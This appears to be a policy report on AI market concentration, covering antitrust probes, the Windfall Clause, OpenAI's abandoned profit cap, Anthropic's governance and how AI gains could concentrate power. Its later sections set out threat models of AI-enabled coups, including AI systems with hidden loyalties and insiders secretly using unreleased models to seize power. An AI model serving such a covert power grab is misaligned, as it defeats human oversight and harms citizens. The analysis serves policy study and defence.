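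The FTC's best-known AI investigation in 2026 was about consumer protection rather than competition. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) describes it as a consumer protection inquiry, and Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency is using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. The inquiry could be expensive for Anthropic and OpenAI and change how they design their models. But the FTC would not have to show that either company has a monopoly, and a ruling that a company misled its users would not require that company to lower its prices.

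In December 2025, the European Commission opened two competition cases about AI, one over Google's use of publishers' work in its AI products and the other over Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots from WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority, which had already been investigating Meta for five months, ordered the company that month to suspend its WhatsApp terms while the investigation continued. Such interim orders are the fastest tool regulators have, but they work when a company is doing something specific that a regulator can tell it to stop, so they can't be used against a developer just for having the best model.

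### Regulate, compete or wait

Narechania and Sitaraman think AI has the cost structure of a natural monopoly, and they want governments to act before a monopoly forms. They draw on the law of railways, telephone networks and power companies. A government might regulate a developer's prices, require it to serve all customers on equal terms, or keep it out of businesses that depend on its model. It could also fund new competitors or build a public one. Goldstein and Salib oppose most of these measures, but they say one argument for acting early is that an established monopolist would be better able to resist regulation.

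Under utility regulation, an official sets a price that covers the company's costs and a reasonable profit. If a developer spends $1 billion training a model and $5 billion answering a billion questions, a price of about $6 a question would cover its costs. The official can easily check the electricity bill, but would also have to decide how much research the company may charge its customers for. Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster in AI because even leading experts disagree about which research will work. They would rather let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They also point out that utility regulation conflicts with the other proposals, because it leaves a single supplier in place while they are meant to create more.

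Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public developer would achieve much, because private investors already spend enormous sums and everyone competes for the same few researchers. That is a good reason to doubt that it would build the best model, but it could lower prices with a weaker one. In the earlier example, a follower whose contract check was worth $80 to the customer held the leader's price to $25. A public system of that quality would do the same, even if few people used it. Governments could get a similar result by paying for open-weight models.

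The case for waiting relies on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for their work on innovation. Goldstein and Salib use their idea that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need a better product, but not so much that they can't profit from one. The 1992 paper they cite supports only half of this, because in its model more market power leads to more research. Aghion, Howitt and three colleagues brought the two halves together in 2005, when they found that innovation in British industries was highest at moderate levels of competition.

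Suppose a better model would cost $15 billion to develop.

| Market | Profit without the new model | Profit with it | Gain before development costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals copy every model at once | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Two close rivals, and copying takes time | $0 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| One developer with no rivals | $30 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |

Only the developer with a close rival would build the new model. The monopolist earns more in total, but much of the new model's profit would replace profit it already earns from the old one.

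Goldstein and Salib think today's market is close to the middle row, with about four companies at the frontier and followers a few months behind. If so, a price cap could stop research that benefits everyone. The same reasoning doesn't support waiting once the followers have dropped out, because the market is then in the bottom row. Jamison's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (2026) goes further and calls the fear that a few dominant firms would stifle innovation "mostly wrong". His argument might hold for large firms that compete with one another, but it is less persuasive for a firm with no competitors.

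### What a bust could do to competition

Followers could run out of money and disappear. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the financial panic of 1893, railways that owned about a quarter of American track went bankrupt, and bankers led by J.P. Morgan reorganised many of them into a few large systems. Tim Wu's *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) describes how Morgan later tried to combine about 336 transport firms in the north-east into one monopoly.

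OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue, so it depends on investors. If they stopped funding it, a company with profits from other businesses, such as Google, could buy its data centres and hire its staff. American merger law makes such purchases easier in a crisis, because a buyer can defend a merger that would normally be illegal by showing that the other firm is about to fail, cannot reorganise in bankruptcy and has found no buyer that would do less harm to competition. In a crash, the dominant companies might be the only ones with enough cash to buy a failing rival.

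*After the AI Crash* (2026), a report published by Vanderbilt University, proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. Officials would then pay much less for a public competitor than during a boom. The report also proposes utility-style regulation and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges governments to refuse to rescue large technology companies. Refusing would punish reckless borrowing, but it could also help create a monopoly if the company that failed was the leader's last serious rival.

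### The Windfall Clause

A government or a company can also share out the profit without changing prices. As in Jackson and Kanik's model, a tax on profit need not change a monopolist's price, so customers who cannot afford the AI still go without it.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most detailed voluntary plan. Developers would sign a binding contract to donate money on a schedule that works like income tax brackets. A developer would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% (the windfall threshold) and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

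With gross world product at $120 trillion, a developer that made $2.4 trillion would pay nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the last $1.2 trillion.

| Yearly profit before tax | Share of gross world product | Payment | Share of profit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.08% | $0 | 0% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $11 billion | 0.9% |
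| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% |
| $60 trillion | 50% | $26.2 trillion | 44% |

No AI developer earns close to these sums. In 2020, only the oil company Saudi Aramco made enough to owe anything. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, annualized, is about $261 billion, on which it would owe roughly $1.4 billion. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but competition holds their profits to $100 billion each. The companies would owe nothing, which is reasonable because their customers would already have the gains.

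O’Keefe and colleagues address several ways a developer might evade its pledge. It might move its profit to a subsidiary, so the contract should cover the whole group. It might sell its AI to a company that had not signed, but the money from the sale would count as profit too. They are less confident about a developer that openly breaks its promise. It would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, with the best AI to help its lawyers, and it might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest giving the organisation that distributes the money an ownership stake in the developer and access to the same AI for use in court, but someone would still have to be able to enforce those rights.

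The schedule could also miss much of a developer's wealth, especially if the developer keeps its AI for itself. A company that used its robots to build more robots could become extremely rich while selling very little. Accountants generally record what a company builds for its own use at cost, so much of this wealth might never appear as profit.

Deciding who controls the money is a separate difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues want whoever distributes it to spend well, resist improper influence, have political legitimacy and be acceptable to the developers. These aims can conflict, since a developer may prefer a charity whose trustees it knows, while the public may trust only a body that answers to voters.

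### Why a developer would sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect the clause to appeal to developers that think a windfall is unlikely, because it costs them little and may please employees and the public. They regard the project as urgent because the clause becomes expensive once a developer expects a windfall.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model the decision as a race. Each developer can go faster by taking less care, and if the winner's AI causes a disaster, everyone gets nothing. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster is

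safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the winner's lead in ability over the next developer, and e measures how much developers hate losing to one another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). Under a clause, each pledges a share τ of the prize, and e shrinks to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

where d is how much they dislike seeing the money go to good causes, on the same scale. Losing becomes less painful, so they take more care.

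Suppose e is 0.8 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader then avoids disaster 25% of the time. If all the developers pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, it avoids disaster 45% of the time. The leader gives away half its winnings but values that half at 80% of what it would be worth if kept, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41 of the full prize.

The result depends on developers caring about the good causes. If d is 1, so that they value a donated dollar no more than a disaster, the clause leaves safety at 25% and halves the leader's payoff. The result also depends on the race being close. A leader that is 0.8 ahead can already be completely safe, and signing would reduce its payoff by 10%. Bova and colleagues find that developers rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's abilities, but the most likely exception is a developer with a decisive lead, whose promise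 matters most.

### OpenAI's abandoned cap

OpenAI once had a stronger commitment than the Windfall Clause. When it created a company to raise money in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to the non-profit that controlled the company. It expected to set lower caps for later investors. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI abolished the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

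Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under a cap of 100 times, so that they could take out at most $1 trillion.

| Total paid out | Non-profit's amount under the cap | Non-profit's amount with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $50 trillion | $49 trillion | $13 trillion |

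The change made the non-profit better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but much worse off in the case Altman had in mind when he talked about the light cone. The right to extra shares would narrow the gap in that case. The cap was legally binding, but OpenAI could still remove it with the consent of its investors and regulators, years before it had earned enough for the cap to matter.

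### Public funds and public stakes

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares if stockholders agreed. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, the fund could hold 15% once Anthropic was worth 7.6 times the baseline. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges together would commit about 20% of its shares to the public benefit.

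At a value of $2.2 trillion, 5% of Anthropic is worth $110 billion. But the fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, so the shares it holds cost other stockholders nothing until it sells them or gives them away. Cellini (2026) points out in *A Share of the Rent* that an American private foundation must pay out 5% of its assets each year, but a fund of this type does not have to. In late October he found no sign that Anthropic had scheduled the stockholder vote. The vote should be easy to win once the company is public, because its co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

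Few people could enforce Anthropic's duties to the public as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over those duties, so a worker who lost a job to Claude could not. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

Plans for public ownership are even less settled. Cellini cites a Financial Times report from July 2026 that Altman had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $43 billion, as part of an arrangement covering every leading American developer. Cellini found no later news of it. Elon Musk has promised one SpaceX share to every child in America, which would cost about $10.5 billion, or $146 a child.

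Senator Bernie Sanders' bill, S.4825, would take far more through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund that his office expects to be worth about $7 trillion. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that harm the public, and the companies would have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. Taxing existing shares does not change which prices are most profitable. But investors who expected Congress to repeat the tax would pay less for new shares, making it harder for developers to raise money.

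### What binds a developer now

The next table applies each claim separately to a developer that makes $12 trillion a year, a tenth of gross world product, and pays out all its profit.

| Claim on the profit | Amount each year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US corporate income tax at 21%, without deductions | $2.5 trillion | Law |
| Windfall Clause | $2.2 trillion | Proposal, binding only on a developer that signs |
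| Anthropic's fund at 5% | $0.6 trillion | Company plan, subject to a stockholder vote |
| US government stake of 5% | $0.6 trillion | Reported discussions |
| Sanders bill | $6 trillion | Bill introduced in June 2026 |

Of these measures, only the ordinary income tax already applies to every American developer, and a fast-growing company can postpone much of it. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of domestic research and most new equipment immediately. If a developer earned $100 billion and spent $80 billion of it on research and chips, it would owe 21% tax on the remaining $20 billion, or $4.2 billion. It would owe more when it stopped expanding, but a company that planned to outgrow the rest of the economy would have no reason to stop, so it could keep postponing much of its tax.

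Most of the tax on a dominant American developer's profit would go to the United States, even though some of that profit would come from customers in countries such as Brazil or Kenya. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as an argument for a clause that shares money across borders. It is also a reason for other countries to tax AI services themselves, although a developer with no rivals could respond by raising its prices there or leaving.

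## What each answer implies for the concentration of power

A tax could take most of a dominant developer's profit but leave the same few people deciding what its AI does. A developer could therefore capture a small share of the gains and still be very powerful.

### Profit, ownership and control

Profit is the money a firm has left after paying its costs. Ownership is a legal claim on that profit, and control is the ability to decide what the firm's AI does and who may use it. In a large AI developer, profit, ownership and control can belong to different people.

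Anthropic deliberately separates financial gains from control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a company that owns a single special share, so nobody can outvote them, as Wise (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO Live*. They cast those votes together if a majority of them agree, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) ("Anthropic on the eve of its listing"), so four people can decide most stockholder votes.

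Yet the founders elect only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company and can therefore weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. The trustees choose their own successors. For one of the trust's four seats, a board committee can reject the trustees' choice and let employees vote on it. The agreement that governs the trust is private, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so outsiders cannot tell how easily stockholders could dissolve the trust.

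Most of the board therefore answers to people with no claim on the profit. Ordinary investors do have a claim, but they cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. Giving a public fund 5% of the shares would change who gets the money but hardly affect who controls the company.

Even a board may have less control than the people who work with the AI every day. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) asks who rules Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself.

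### When one developer takes most of the gains

If AI could do any intellectual work, the market for AI would be the entire economy. Korinek and Vipra expect that whoever dominated such a market would gain unprecedented social and political power as well as money. They do not explain in detail how this would happen, but the Oxford economist Carvalho does in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), which describes a worst case, not a forecast.

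Lobbying is the cheapest step. Companies and other groups spent about $4.4 billion lobbying the US federal government in 2024. A developer with an annual profit of $12 trillion, a tenth of gross world product, could match that with less than 0.04% of its profit. But a developer with a profit of only $100 billion could match it with 4.4%, so a developer could gain this kind of influence without capturing nearly all the gains from AI.

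A dominant developer would stand out more for what it could buy. Carvalho imagines AI companies that borrow cheaply because the government backs them, and use the money to buy land, power stations, chipmakers and businesses that use AI. Spending $12 trillion a year, a developer would need 33 years to buy the world's $400 trillion of productive capital. But it would not need all of it, because owning the chip factories and power stations would let it decide which rivals could operate.

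Firms that stayed independent could still lose their profits to the developer. Suppose a company replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $4 million. Once the staff have gone, hiring and training new ones would cost $5 million on top of the $10 million a year. A developer without rivals could then charge up to $15 million for the next year. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that foresaw it would insist on a long contract before dismissing anyone.

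The government could also become dependent on AI companies. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, and most of that money came from wages. If AI replaced much of the workforce, this revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. Carvalho expects the government would have to "strike a deal" with the AI companies to tax profits instead, and that the companies would gain a say in how the government spent the money.

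A developer could also punish its opponents by cutting off their AI, or by quietly giving them a worse version. If a newspaper's AI made slightly more mistakes after the paper criticised the developer, the paper would struggle to prove that the change was deliberate. Withdrawing AI from a whole country would disrupt it much as a general strike does, but a few executives could order it.

All this assumes that the profits last. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith gives a reason they might. In contests such as computer security, lawsuits and financial trading, an older model may be worth little against an opponent with the newest one. If a bank's attackers have the best model, the bank has to buy it too, and cheap open-weight models no longer limit what the developer can charge for the best one. Smith fears that a fairly small number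 of people could control most of the economy's purchasing power and, in the extreme case, hold all the power in the world.

Smith explains why followers might lose customers, but not why there would be only one leader. If two developers have equally good models, they will compete for the bank's business no matter how badly it needs protection. Smith thought Anthropic and OpenAI were leaving the others behind, but Meta has since released a model that Patience places at the frontier. Some security work also needs to be done only once, because the bank doesn't have to fix the same flaw again.

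### When governments could not take the power back

Governments have courts, police and armies, so they can tax a company, regulate it or take it over. In the Second World War, as Carvalho notes, Henry Ford's factories switched from making cars to bombers. A government is in a strong position while the developer still needs its permits and power lines, and while the government can raise taxes and buy AI elsewhere.

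Foreign governments are in a much weaker position. Brazil can't nationalise a data centre in Texas. It could tax the developer's Brazilian subsidiary, but the developer could register its technology in a tax haven and charge the subsidiary so much to use it that little taxable profit remained in Brazil.

The developer's own government might not want to act. Carvalho expects the United States to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data because it wants to stay ahead of China and needs economic growth. It might then finance them, guard their secrets and limit competition among them. Officials who had tied national security to one company would be reluctant to weaken that company.

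Nationalisation also transfers control of the AI without dividing it, so whoever led the government would command both the state and the AI. Today, leaders depend on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and have to worry about protests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks. Citizens could then find it hard to make the government share the gains, even if it had the legal power to do so. If the developer had built the surveillance systems and weapons, the government might not be able to rely on them in a dispute with the developer.

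### Small profits and great power

In Goldstein and Salib's 2045 scenario, four AI developers each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but only $100 billion in profit. They start with a gross world product of $110 trillion and assume growth of 10% a year, which takes it to $672 trillion by 2045 (110 × 1.1¹⁹). China and South Korea have grown that fast for long periods, but the world never has. By 2045, the four developers have automated about 6% of the economy, and each has about 15 times the revenue of Walmart or Amazon today.

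If rivals and followers keep prices close to the cost of running the models, each developer would have a profit margin of only 1%, like an American grocery chain. AI investors would do poorly, while the rest of society would gain enormously. Goldstein and Salib think wealth might be more equal than it is today.

They chose the 1% margin to illustrate strong competition, and the profits depend heavily on it. The next table shows the profits at two other margins, with their revenue figure unchanged.

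| Profit margin | Profit of each developer | All four developers' share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the scenario | $0.1 trillion | 0.06% |
| 15%, Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter of 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 0.9% |
| 56%, Nvidia's latest net margin | $5.6 trillion | 3.3% |

Goldstein and Salib nonetheless call these firms "immensely powerful". They don't explain why, but one reason may be how much spending each firm's managers control. At a 1% margin, each firm spends $9.9 trillion a year, or 1.5% of world output. The same share of today's output would be about $1.8 trillion, roughly what all levels of government in France spend.

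The firm's managers also direct an enormous workforce of AI systems. Suppose a year of skilled work by AI costs $5,000. If the managers diverted 1% of the firm's spending to their own projects, they would have the equivalent of almost 20 million skilled workers. Ordinary investors would object because the diversion would use up nearly all of the firm's profit, but founders who hold most of the votes could ignore them.

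Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that such a workforce would in effect make some organisations 10 or 100 times as large, while others without similar AI stayed the same size. She mainly imagines the larger organisations turning the public against their opponents or making shrewder deals, rather than building robot armies.

Developers can also favour some customers over others without charging anyone more. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because it was so good at hacking, and according to Smith, the company planned to use the model to find flaws in critical systems first. The delay may well have been the responsible choice, but it let a private company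 decide whose systems to protect first.

Competition limits this power in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, because a customer that one developer refuses to serve can go to the other three. Competition would not protect customers if all four refused, whether because they colluded or because a government told them to.

### When the gains go to someone else

If AI developers keep little of the gains, a few people elsewhere may still capture them. Goldstein and Salib warn that another company in the supply chain, such as ASML or TSMC, could do so. If the four developers in their scenario spent half of their $39.6 trillion in costs on chips from one supplier with Nvidia's margin, that supplier would make about $11 trillion a year, nearly 28 times the developers' combined profit. Goldstein and Salib take no view on whether chipmakers will keep their present position, since AMD, Intel and Google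 are trying to compete with Nvidia.

Companies that build products on top of AI could also take the gains. Carvalho compares this to the internet boom of the late 1990s, when investors expected equipment suppliers such as Cisco to make the largest profits. Google, Facebook and Amazon did better by building services that used the equipment. An AI-based service could grow even faster than they did because it would need few employees. Cheap AI from competing developers would help such a company by lowering its costs.

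Even without a monopoly, the gains could go to owners of capital in general. If many firms own AI and robots that can do every job, competition keeps prices low, but wages also fall. People who live on wages are better off only if their wages fall by less than prices do.

Carvalho thinks this could undermine democracy however many AI companies there are. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states partly because they needed workers and feared unrest. With capable robots, they would no longer need workers. They might not even need customers, because a family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots that grew its food and ran its household. Without sales or wages, a government would have little to tax. Better surveillance could also reduce elites' fear of unrest. Carvalho cites a study by Martin Beraja and colleagues,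 who found that local governments in China responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these helped suppress later unrest.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most of them do no paid work, yet in rich democracies they receive large payments from the state because they vote. People who lost their jobs to AI could vote for similar payments if elections still decided who governed. But pensioners have never had to defend their income in a country where hardly anyone worked, so their success is limited evidence of what would happen there.

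Owning capital might not be a lasting source of power either. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that AI could change the world so thoroughly that property relations lose all meaning. A share in a robot factory is valuable only while courts enforce the owner's rights and the robots follow the courts' orders. If the robots obeyed someone else, that person would control the factory regardless of who owned the shares.

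### Seizing power without making a profit

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a state. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed help from many soldiers and officials, and enough refusals could stop it. If AI did those people's jobs, the plotters would need only the AI to obey. Davidson and his colleagues worry about AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems that conceal whom they serve, and a few people having sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning or hacking.

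*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of sole access in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the next model before its release. Without proper oversight, they gradually begin to use it to gain power for themselves.

None of this requires a profit. A head of state could attempt it with AI that the government had bought, and a developer's managers could attempt it even if the company was losing money, as OpenAI is. Someone must pay for the chips, but investors or taxpayers can do that.

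A developer whose lead is too short to earn it much money could still have time to seize power. In the earlier example of a task that keeps its value for ten years, a six-month monopoly was worth only 5% of the total, but a coup may take just days. The leader could then shut down rivals that would have caught up in the seventh month. Low prices might even make hidden loyalties more dangerous, since more ministries and armies could afford the same developer's AI.

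The argument is strongest if governments let AI replace most of the people whose cooperation a coup now requires. A group with highly capable AI but no access to weapons or government systems would still have to persuade or deceive many people. Colleagues might notice the group's unusual use of the company's computers, and well-designed AI might refuse to help. Davidson and his colleagues therefore recommend training AI to refuse, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the best systems.

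A leader could also gain lasting power legally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that the leader might file broad patents on an unprecedented scale or shape regulations in its own favour while it was still ahead. Unlike a coup, these methods depend partly on money, since patents are valuable mainly to someone who can afford to defend them.

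### Whether several developers are safer than one

Several developers could keep one another in check, because if one tried to seize power, the others would have AI good enough to detect and resist the attempt. For similar reasons, Korinek and Vipra see competition policy as a way to limit power as well as lower prices.

But they also warn that developers in a race may neglect safety research to get ahead. If AI became dangerous enough, they write, governments might have to give up some competition to keep people safe, and companies might have to stop publishing powerful open-weight models. In the race model by Bova and colleagues, developers also take less care when the race is close.

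Adding developers tends to increase the risk of a disaster, because one careless developer can cause one however careful the others are. It also tends to reduce the risk that someone seizes power, because an attempt succeeds only if nobody stops it, and more developers would be in a position to do so. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how the balance between these risks might change.

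| | One developer | Four developers, equally careful | Four developers, less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any given developer causes a disaster | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Chance that any given developer seizes power | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that at least one of these things happens | 12% | 11% | 18% |

With these numbers, having four developers is slightly safer than having one if competition leaves their caution unchanged, and clearly worse if it doubles each one's chance of causing a disaster. But if a single developer had a 30% chance of seizing power, its total risk would be 31%, and four developers would be safer even with that doubling. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a monopolist would be to abuse its position and how much care developers give up when they race, and nobody has good estimates of either.

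Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos shows that competition does not always prevent caution, though it is a single case. Anthropic may have found it easier to wait because its model was unusually good at hacking and rivals were not selling anything equivalent.

The number of developers matters less if they all answer to the same authority. Four American companies that had to obey one president would do little to restrain that president. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, and access to the best AI spread among many groups within each country. Then even a single leading developer would face customers and governments with capable AI of their own.

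Carvalho would have competition policy limit how much of the economy one company controls, rather than focus on harm to consumers. The change would matter in a future like Goldstein and Salib's, where four companies in 2045 sell excellent AI at almost no profit. An official who looked only at prices would find nothing to object to.
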